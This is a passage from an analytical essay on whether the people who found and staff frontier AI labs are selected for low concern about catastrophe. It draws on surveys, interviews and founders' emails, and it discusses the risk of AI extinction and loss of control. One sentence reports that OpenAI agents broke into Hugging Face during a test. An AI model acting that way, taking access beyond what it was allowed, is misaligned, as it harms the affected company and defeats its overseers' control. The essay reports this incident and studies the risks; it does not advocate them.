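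Risk attitude predicted entry among people who had been in regular employment, but made no detectable difference among those who had been unemployed or out of the labour force. The latter group may, like Carla, have had fewer good alternatives. But it included only 69 entrants, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Engineers who could work at a frontier lab usually have other good offers, so their preferences can have more influence on where they go.

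The study's main weakness is its small number of entrants. The lottery was also hypothetical and measured attitudes to fixed odds, whereas a skilled founder can improve the odds of a business succeeding and an overconfident one can misjudge them. Caliendo and colleagues also counted as entrepreneurs everyone whose main activity was self-employment, apart from groups such as farmers. That definition covers both a self-employed translator and the founder of an AI company, who may have little in common.

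### From personal risk to risk imposed on others

These results give some support to Jones's conjecture that the entrepreneurs who design AI are unusually tolerant of risk, but only for risks to their own money. His argument also requires that they be more willing to accept a risk of human extinction. Someone who would bet her savings on a start-up might refuse to risk a stranger's life, and a cautious saver might release a dangerous product with little hesitation.

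None of the four studies measured willingness to endanger other people. Barke and Jenkins-Smith's survey of scientists did, but it doesn't show whether the scientists who were more willing to endanger others were also more willing to risk their own money or safety.

The stronger this link is, the more we can learn about AI from the labour studies. Suppose founders are selected only for their willingness to take personal risks and are one standard deviation above average on that trait. If the trait has a correlation of 0.3 with the acceptance threshold for catastrophe, their thresholds would be 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. In the earlier example, that would raise the average threshold from 5% to about 8%, whereas selection on the threshold itself raised it to 15%. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. If it were zero, selecting founders for their willingness to take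 personal risks would have no effect on how much risk of catastrophe they accept.

People can avoid the risk of falling off a roof at work by turning down roofing jobs, but an engineer who turns down a job at a frontier lab faces nearly the same risk of an AI catastrophe as one who joins. Lab work is also well paid and physically safe, so personal caution is a weak reason to stay out.

Caution could even lead some people to join. One motive Jasmine Sun reported is the wish to secure one's own position, which is more like buying insurance than gambling and would attract people who worry about their future income.

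Founders and early employees are more likely to be selected for personal risk tolerance, since a new company may fail and leave them with worthless shares. But a founder with rich backers may have little of their own money at stake. Later recruits to a large, well-funded lab take less financial risk, although how they are paid could still affect who applies. Dohmen and Falk suggest that firms may want cautious people as safety officers and should perhaps avoid tying their pay to results. By the same reasoning, a lab that paid its safety staff mostly in shares might discourage some of the cautious people it needs.

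A better test would give candidates two lotteries before they decide whether to accept a lab's offer. Both would have the same odds, but one would risk the candidate's own money and the other would risk the money of strangers who hadn't agreed to the bet. Researchers would also record each candidate's risk estimate and other job offers. If candidates who joined took more risks with strangers' money than those who declined, despite similar risk estimates and job offers, that would be much better evidence of selection on willingness to impose risk. Even then, willingness to risk strangers' money might not extend to risking their lives.

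## What AI researchers and lab staff say about the risk

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. These surveys are AI's closest equivalent to the studies of toxicologists and nanotechnologists, and they show that many AI researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. They show much less about builders, who are probably a small part of the sample. Most of what we know about builders' risk estimates comes from small surveys, interviews and what lab employees said publicly in September 2026.

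### AI Impacts' surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Each respondent saw one of three randomly assigned questions about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing such an outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
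| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Respondents gave higher probabilities when asked about a catastrophe from losing control of AI than when asked about one from AI in general, as respondents had in 2022, even though the first can't be more likely than the second, which includes it. A change of wording can therefore double the median, so two groups' answers can be reliably compared only if both answered the same question.

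Researchers in industry and academia answered the same questions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2025 defence of the survey's methods, both groups' median answers were at least 5% in 2023. Researchers in industry therefore don't seem to dismiss the risk, but "industry" includes many companies that are not trying to build the most capable general systems.

The next survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that the median answer to the first question rose to 10%, and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three versions, the average answer from 1,489 people was 18.2%. Of these people, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

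The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more respondents choose the higher figure. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents had already given at least 10%, depending on the question.

AI Impacts thinks the 2024 survey under-represents researchers at frontier labs, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences the survey sampled from. Adding these builders would hardly change the median, whatever they believe. If 100 of them joined the 1,489 respondents and all answered below 10%, the median would fall from 10% to about 9% on the bell curve used in the earlier worked example. A survey of the whole field can't show whether builders are unusually optimistic unless it reports their answers separately.

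### Who answers the surveys

About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to take its 2024 survey replied, compared with 15% in 2023. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a forum post about the 2023 results, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey.

If people who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 51% found in 2024 would mean that only about 34% of the researchers invited held that view.

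AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that the bias was that large in 2023. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. AI Impacts concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more eager to take part, but only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

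The best evidence comes from respondents who had given those impacts little or no thought, because they had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about AI risk. Their median was also 5%, so it's unlikely that a minority of worried, highly engaged respondents produced the overall result. A smaller bias in the mean is still possible, because the mean depends more on people with very high estimates.

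Some biases have the opposite effect. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than others to reply and had a higher median risk estimate, so more replies from them would have raised the average.

### Hope and worry in the same people

Many researchers who expect AI to go well also think it could go terribly wrong. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

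Portfolio reports that in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. This gap gives some support to the mildest version of the self-selection claim. But the question was about AI's overall effect, and a person can expect large benefits while putting the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

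Only 3% of the more than 4,000 AI researchers in another survey named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the other findings, because someone who thinks extinction is 5% likely may still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

Differing definitions of catastrophe make surveys even harder to compare. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, consulted in late 2025, gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Its examples of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause, so the finding is less alarming than it sounds next to AI Impacts' results.

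AI Impacts' respondents also disagreed about how fast to proceed. In 2024, 34% thought faster progress over the next five years would be best for humanity's future, 34% preferred slower progress and 29% favoured the current pace. Since 51% put the risk at 10% or more, if the two sets of answers represent the same population, at least one respondent in six put the risk that high without wanting AI to slow down. These respondents may be willing to accept a high risk, or they may doubt that slower progress would reduce it. In either case, their risk estimates alone wouldn't be enough to predict how they would act.

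### Industry, academia and safety research

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compares safety researchers with other people in academia and industry. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
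| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

On the first two statements, people in industry were a little less worried than academics, as the self-selection argument predicts. But only about 14 people from industry answered, judging from the published averages and percentages. The difference of 0.30 on the first statement is smaller than its standard error of roughly 0.35, so it could easily be chance. People in industry were slightly less confident than academics that they could turn a misbehaving AI off.

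The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much larger, but the averages could be based on as few as seven safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Field's results are therefore better evidence of who goes into AI safety than of who goes into industry, and his industry group wasn't limited to frontier labs.

These comparisons are harder to interpret because staff at frontier labs probably hear the arguments about AI risk more often than a typical conference author does. In both AI Impacts' 2023 survey and Field's, people who had thought more about AI risk tended to be more worried. If hearing the arguments raises people's estimates, lab staff could report the same risk as other AI researchers even if the labs had attracted people who started out less worried.

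### A filter that raises risk estimates

People who join a frontier lab usually think that advanced AI is feasible and may arrive soon. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 has less reason to devote a career to it or to fear it in the near future. Selection for short timelines can therefore raise lab staff's risk estimates, while selection for confidence in safety lowers them.

Expecting AGI sooner and considering it less dangerous can cancel out in an overall risk estimate. Suppose AI researchers outside the labs put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 50%, and the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe at 20%. Their overall risk estimate is 10%. If builders put those chances at 90% and 11%, their overall estimate is also about 10%. A survey that asked only for the overall figure would find no difference between the groups, even though builders consider the technology itself about half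 as dangerous.

Disagreements about when AGI will arrive affect risk estimates most over short periods. Nearly everyone who thinks AGI is possible may expect it within a century, so these disagreements have little effect on estimates for that period. Over ten years, they could account for most of the difference between two people's estimates.

AI Impacts' surveys provide weak evidence that people who expect human-level AI sooner also see more risk. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it 11 years sooner than other respondents and gave higher risk estimates. In Field's survey, safety researchers were the least likely to consider AGI too distant to worry about and the most likely to think existing methods could produce it.

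AI Impacts found that AGI researchers forecast human-level AI two decades sooner than other AI researchers did, and this is the main evidence that AGI researchers are selected for short timelines. The collection of public statements behind the comparison includes only 13 made by AGI researchers since 2000 and 16 by other AI researchers. It also includes six from futurists, who expected human-level AI slightly sooner than the AGI researchers did. Futurists write about the technology without necessarily building it, so an interest in AGI may be enough to explain the shorter forecasts.

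AI Impacts treats two decades as roughly the most that selection could explain, but another old survey suggests a smaller difference. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports answers collected more than a decade earlier. The median respondent in a group of AGI researchers gave 2040 as the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing, eight years before the median of 2048 in a group interested in the philosophy and theory of AI. This comparison group differs from the one AI Impacts used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also lists the selection of optimistic researchers among the weaknesses of expert surveys, but it cites AI Impacts for this and adds no new data.

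More recent interviews do include frontier lab staff. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from labs and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that AI could start improving itself and set off explosive growth. Lab researchers could therefore find one of the main routes to catastrophe more plausible than academics do. But 25 interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and lab researchers may have been less sceptical because they had seen more of what the newest systems could do.

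Company leaders seem to expect even faster progress. Portfolio reports that the median member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of forecasts about AI, expects much less progress than the heads of the leading labs do. Lab leaders have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, so their forecasts are weaker evidence of selection than anonymous answers from their staff would be.

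If this second filter is strong, a high estimate of the risk from someone building AI is only weak evidence against the self-selection argument. Someone who puts the risk at 15% because she expects AGI in three years may still be more confident in her company's safety work than nearly anyone outside it. An interviewer could find this out only by asking what she thinks will happen if AGI arrives.

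### What lab employees said in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes his claim that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

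Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas staff at Anthropic understood them well but were caught in a race to get there first. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes his claim that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private.

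If Coxon is right, self-selection may work differently at the two labs. OpenAI would have more people who have not fully grasped the danger, and Anthropic more who accept it or believe that others would go ahead without them. An average across all builders would hide this difference. Coxon's account is valuable because he trained models, while many of the employees who speak publicly about catastrophe work on safety. But he is one person describing his colleagues, and he had just resigned in protest. People who leave over safety are likely to be more worried than those who stay, and may more readily remember conversations that supported their decision.

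His statement also doesn't show how worried his colleagues are, because someone can earnestly believe that AI could kill everyone whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, supported Coxon. The L.A. Times reports that he put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade. The newspaper's summary of the article changes this to "this decade", which would leave about three or four years. Spread evenly, a 10% risk is about 1% a year over ten years, but 2% to 3% over the shorter period. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger considered current risks low and that his figure applied to a future without proper safeguards.

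*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several such estimates. More come from video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published on its site frominside.ai. The Czech technology site SMARTmania describes the interviews in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

| Who | Chance of human extinction | Period | Condition |
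|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Ten years | No proper safeguards, in Maxwell's version |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None given | None reported |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

These figures can't be sensibly averaged. Williams's 70%, reported second-hand, is for a world in which nobody intervenes, and he might give a much lower figure for the world he expects. Other statements include no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

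We also can't compare them with the 10% median from the AI Impacts survey. Its respondents answered in December 2024, 21 months before Coxon resigned, and AI systems improved a great deal in between. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test, which may have raised many people's estimates. AI Impacts asked about permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and its main question had no deadline. An estimate of more than 10% for extinction alone within ten years is therefore a stronger claim than the survey's 10%.

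Palisade says it approached interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. It had published 12 of its 22 interviews by the time of SMARTmania's report, and the only person from Anthropic among the 12 had already left the company. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, urged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

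The interviews show that some well-informed builders think the risk is very high, which rules out the simplest self-selection claim, that everyone who is seriously worried stays away. They provide little evidence for or against more defensible versions of the claim. In the earlier example with varying thresholds, selection lowered the average risk estimate from 10% to 3.2%, but about one entrant in five still had an estimate above 10%. At that rate, a lab with 1,000 builders would have about 200 people who could describe a high risk to Palisade in an interview.

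### Selection among the worried

The people who warn about AI are also a selected group. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They answered before a summit for people concerned about existential risk, and few people who put the danger at 0.1% would spend their careers on it or be invited.

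A weak filter could produce that figure. If risk estimates follow the same bell curve as before, with a median of 10%, and people go into AI safety only if their estimate is above about 7%, the filter would exclude 40% of the group. The average estimate of the rest, taken in log-odds, would be 25%. The safety leaders' higher estimate therefore doesn't show that they know more than other AI researchers, though they may well, since they have spent longer on the question.

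People who attend events on AI risk are also self-selected. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, attendees answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey before the discussion began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for AI researchers. Self-selection is a likely reason for the gap, though the question also differed slightly and more than two years had passed since the survey.

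Safety researchers' risk estimates vary by employer, as toxicologists' do. In an earlier survey of 44 people, discussed under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave much higher estimates than the other respondents. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute, Soares works there, and it shares their view of superhuman AI. People who doubt that view are unlikely to apply for a job there, and those who join work alongside colleagues who hold it.

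A poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet shows a similar cluster. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the highest estimates, between 60% and 80% by 2050, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a Swedish university. They may have reached the same conclusion separately or persuaded one another. Others in the poll thought the risk was low, and some said that nobody knows enough to estimate it. Most surveys leave out the views of this last group, because a median includes only people who give a number.

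Self-selection may also affect which arguments get developed. Someone who finds the case for catastrophe convincing may spend years refining it, while someone who finds it weak usually goes back to other work. A newcomer will then find many detailed arguments for a high risk estimate and fewer detailed replies, even if good replies exist. The labs have the money and the motive to produce such replies, but a company that believes its product is safe can release it without writing them.

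So we can infer little from the gap between builders and safety researchers about which group has moved further from informed opinion. If builders put the risk at 3% on average, safety leaders put it at 25%, and an informed group not selected for its views put it at 10%, both builders and safety leaders would be off by a little over one unit in log-odds. AI researchers in general are a better reference point than either group, but they also chose their field, and many of them have barely thought about the question.

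### What a decisive survey would need

To settle whether people who build frontier AI are less worried than equally informed outsiders, a survey would have to sample at random from a complete list of a lab's technical staff. It would compare them with people who turned down an offer from the same lab and know the arguments about risk equally well. It would also have to report safety teams' results separately, because their answers could make a lab's staff look worried overall even if the people training its models are not.

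An outside organisation would have to collect staff's risk estimates and keep them from the employer. If Coxon is right that executives speak more fearfully in private, estimates that colleagues or journalists might see would be too low. Staff who hope to influence regulation might have an incentive to overstate the risk.

The questions should separate the things that a single risk estimate combines:

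- the probability that AGI arrives by a given year;
- the probability of catastrophe if it does, with catastrophe defined in the same words for everyone;
- the highest probability of catastrophe at which the person would still want AGI built;
- whether they would support a long halt that bound every lab.

To tell whether optimists are more likely to enter frontier AI development or people's views change after they enter, survey researchers would have to ask people about the risk before they start work and every year afterward, even if they leave.

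The survey need not be large. If the true gap were as big as in the earlier example (3.2% for builders against 10% for others), about 30 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. A gap the size of the one between nanotechnology developers and regulators would require about 80 in each group for the same chance. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers and Palisade filmed 22, so a small research team could reach these numbers. Getting a random sample is much harder because a lab would have to share its staff list and its record of declined offers.

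## Who founds a frontier AI lab

Very few people decide to found a lab. They need money and some talented colleagues, but nobody else has to agree, so one optimist can go ahead after everyone else has declined, as in the earlier lowest-of-ten calculation. Founders can also keep that power for a long time. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Founders have also left better evidence of their views than their staff, including blog posts, interviews and emails that became court exhibits when Musk sued OpenAI.

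### DeepMind

In 2011, a year after Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, Kruel asked him for the *Interview Series On Risks From AI* how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. Legg said the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and he doubted that anybody had a good estimate. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes this range as his probability of human extinction, but the question was conditional on the AI being badly done, so Legg's overall estimate may have been lower.

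In an interview with Kruel, Legg ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, just ahead of an engineered pathogen, and gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He didn't say why he was building it anyway, but one of his answers may explain it. When Kruel asked whether researchers should learn how to make AI safe before trying to build it, Legg replied that it is hard to make something safe without knowing what it is or how it will work. A reader objected that people can study possible designs without building them.

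The range is too wide to show Legg's route into the field. If he would accept a risk of up to 20%, he could have justified founding the company at the low end of the range but not at the high end. DeepMind has continued to warn of catastrophe. In 2025 it published a paper saying that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and might "permanently destroy humanity", according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against the labs.

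### OpenAI

In his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, published in February 2015, nearly ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity. He wrote that such a machine could wipe people out without malice, by diverting resources they need to some other goal, and that it might not be possible to survive its development. In the second part, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, he called for regulation and said the technology was probably still decades away.

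Three months later, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, which collects court exhibits and emails that OpenAI released. In June he proposed making safety "a first-class requirement" and letting five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. By November he was planning bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity.

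Musk worried mainly about who would control the technology. In February 2016 he wrote to his co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the company won. According to *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026), he told a jury in 2026 that AI could make everyone prosperous "but it could also kill us all", and that he had wanted a counterpoint to Google because he thought Larry Page cared too little about safety. OpenAI's founders also came to distrust one another. In a later dispute, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear of an AI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, so it would be a bad idea to give Musk the chance to become a dictator himself.

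Altman has since sounded much more hopeful. In November 2023 he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" doesn't mention extinction, as the journalist Garrison Lovely notes in The Obsolete Newsletter. Lovely thinks pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators probably explains the change, but allows that Altman may have changed his mind.

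### Anthropic

Dario Amodei was sceptical of AI risk arguments ten years before he co-founded Anthropic. In a discussion that the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) recorded, another participant compared work on AI safety to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that "there may or may not be a bomb", and that if there was one, it might look very different from what people expected.

In 2021 Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, saying they wanted a different approach to making AI safe. In CBS News's *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he called AI an experiment and said Anthropic was trying to put "bumpers or guardrails" on it. He also said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. According to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, he hopes Anthropic's size will help him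 influence the rest of the industry.

Amodei gave his 10 to 25 percent estimate after founding the company, so it doesn't show what he believed when he started it. In September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance of extinction. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he meant outcomes that could include severe misuse or the destabilising of society as well as existential threats.

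We can infer little about Amodei's risk appetite from his willingness to go ahead at a 25% risk of catastrophe, because he believes that others will build advanced AI and that civilisation may not last long without it. If the decision were his alone, going ahead at that risk would make sense only if he thought a catastrophe was less than three times as bad as success would be good.

### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

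Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and in April 2023 he warned that it could destroy civilisation. That spring he signed a public letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. He also started xAI in 2023, and at the trial OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had disclosed this when he signed (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*). We would expect someone who thinks others will build AI anyway to support a pause. But a newcomer with no model of his own also gains when the leaders stop, so Musk's signature is weak evidence of his motive.

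Musk's explanation that he would rather be a participant than a spectator dates from June 2025, two years after he founded xAI. In another remark quoted on the If Anyone Builds It site, he says AI will most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it weren't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. This suggests that he has a high appetite for risk, or at least that he values witnessing the event. He also has a broad idea of how to make AI safe. Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* quotes him comparing AI to a very smart child, whose parents can teach it the right values but can't control it once it grows up.

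Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, after helping to briefly remove Altman as chief executive. In 2023, when OpenAI announced a research programme co-led by Sutskever, it admitted that nobody had a solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. His new company said that safe superintelligence would be its only product. Its name implies that he thinks his team has a reasonable chance of solving the control problem.

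### Meta as a contrast

Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta as a social media company and later added an AI laboratory. For years he dismissed the danger of advanced AI. In 2016 he called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and said that machines would remain subservient unless people really messed something up. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, cited in the Obsolete Newsletter, Zuckerberg used a 2014 meeting to try to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. More recently, Zuckerberg has listed humanity's ability to keep control of superintelligence among his "many important concerns", according to the complaint.

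The table gives the route that best fits each case, along with evidence that points to a different one.

| Lab | Best-supported route | Evidence for another route |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Unclear | Legg's range is compatible with either a low estimate or a high appetite |
| OpenAI | Others will build it anyway | Altman's remark in June 2015 that AI would probably end the world, but there would be "great companies" first |
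| Anthropic | Confidence that its own lab will be safer | Amodei's belief that civilisation is also in danger without AI |
| xAI | Others will build it anyway | Musk's wish to be alive to see it |
| Safe Superintelligence | Confidence that its own lab will be safer | Sutskever's earlier work at OpenAI when no solution existed |
| Meta | Low estimate | Zuckerberg's more recent concern about control |

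Only Zuckerberg clearly fits the simplest self-selection story, in which people build AI because they see little danger in it, and he started building it without founding a lab. The founders were also more worried than most other technology executives. Lovely quotes Jeff Bezos of Amazon calling the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia saying he had never worried about AI. The founders' greater worry may only reflect their high expectations of AI, since such expectations tend to raise risk estimates. So it doesn't show that they were as worried as equally informed people who decided against starting a lab.

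### Confidence in one's own lab

A founder can think the field is very dangerous and still believe that a new lab would reduce the danger. Let q₀ be the risk if an existing lab develops advanced AI first, and q₁ the risk if the founder's own lab does. Founding the lab gives it a probability s of being first, but the extra competition adds an amount a to the total risk. The founder expects to make the world safer if

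s(q₀ − q₁) > a.

Suppose q₀ is 30%, s is 20% and the extra competition adds two percentage points. The new lab must then be at least ten points safer than the others. Someone who thinks her lab would carry a 10% risk expects the total to fall from 30% to 28%, so she founds it and can honestly tell a reporter that the risk is 28%. Someone who agrees with her about the other labs but thinks his own would carry a 25% risk expects the total to rise to 31%, so he stays out.

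Founding therefore selects for confidence in one's own lab, and tends to select people who have overestimated how much safer their lab would be. Suppose the potential founders all put q₀ at 30%. Their estimates of their own safety advantage follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ten points, and half of the variance reflects real differences while half is error. The 16% who think their advantage exceeds the ten-point threshold expect an average advantage of 15 points, but their true advantage averages less than 8. Each of them expects to lower the risk, but on average each new lab raises it by about half a point. A survey only about the danger from existing labs would find no difference between these founders and the people who stayed out.

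The real labs fit this pattern fairly well. Altman and Musk started OpenAI so that Google would not build AGI first, Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to start a lab they thought would do better, and Musk and Sutskever each left OpenAI and later founded competitors. The founders could all have been right that their lab would be safer than the ones before it, but each new lab also added a competitor. One commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* argues that OpenAI's founding dramatically intensified a race in which DeepMind had faced no real competition.

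Another commenter thinks that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it much better than anyone else. If so, founders should show little interest in joining someone else's project to improve it. Altman's first email to Musk fits this prediction, since it moves directly from the problem to a "Manhattan Project for AI" of their own. But Amodei and Sutskever both spent years at OpenAI before starting competitors. Staff who leave a lab because they think it is unsafe have better evidence for their criticism than an outsider does, though they may still overrate their ability to run a safer one.

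Anthropic still makes a version of this claim. It suggests in its 2026 IPO filing that it is best placed to deal with the risks because it is unlike a typical company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

### Whether people who expected alignment to be very hard stayed out

The emails give some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that none of OpenAI's founders expected alignment to be very hard. Most of the founders' safety plans concern who would own the technology and who could approve its release. None includes a method for making a machine pursue the goals its owners intend.

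Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) made a related criticism six days after OpenAI's launch, arguing that the plan to share its work widely made sense only if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. Altman's reason for the plan, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's reprint of the essay, *Should AI Be Open*, was that many AIs would together restrain the occasional bad actor. Musk forwarded a message citing the criticism to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Sutskever had considered the possibility that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, but his answer was to keep dangerous knowledge from unscrupulous people, which wouldn't help OpenAI control its own system.

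These emails are an incomplete record, because most became public through a dispute over OpenAI's nonprofit status, to which discussions of alignment may have been irrelevant. Altman had also written that humanity might not survive superhuman AI, which suggests he did not expect alignment to be easy.

Even if the claim is true, it may be weak evidence of selection because so few people were involved. Ten people, including Musk, were on his launch-day email congratulating the team. If one in 20 of the people able to start such a lab expected alignment to be very hard, ten chosen at random would include nobody with that view about 60% of the time. If one in five did, that would happen about 11% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the view as rare and unpopular in 2015, so one in 20 may be closer.

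Anthropic's founders are evidence against the broad claim that worried people don't start labs. They are a poor counterexample to the narrower claim that people who think alignment is extremely hard don't start them, because Amodei's estimate leaves a 75 to 90 percent chance that everything goes fine. Sutskever is a better candidate, because he co-founded Safe Superintelligence after the alignment programme he co-led at OpenAI had admitted that no solution existed. But a problem can be unsolved without being extremely hard, and the admission came eight years after he helped found OpenAI, so it isn't evidence of what he believed in 2015.

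To avoid circular reasoning, researchers testing the claim would have to define "very hard" before looking at who founded a lab. They could collect what potential founders wrote about alignment before 2015, remove the names and any later statements, and ask independent readers to score how hard each writer expected it to be. They would check who started a company only after the scoring was done. They could also survey senior researchers now and see which of them start labs over the next five years. Either method would prevent anyone from dismissing a founder's stated worry as insincere merely because he had founded a lab, but a useful sample would require many companies.

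### Investors as a second filter

A founder also needs someone to pay for computers. In November 2015 Musk thought that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide, but he eventually contributed $38 million. One rich enthusiast can be enough at this stage. If each of 20 investors independently has a 10% chance of backing a founder, the chance that at least one does is 88%.

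Some early investors were themselves worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took part in the 2011 discussion with Amodei, led Anthropic's first funding round. Such investors probably favoured founders who talked seriously about catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that in 2015 a talented executive could raise tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a world-ending issue. To interest these investors, a founder had to be worried about AI but still willing to build it.

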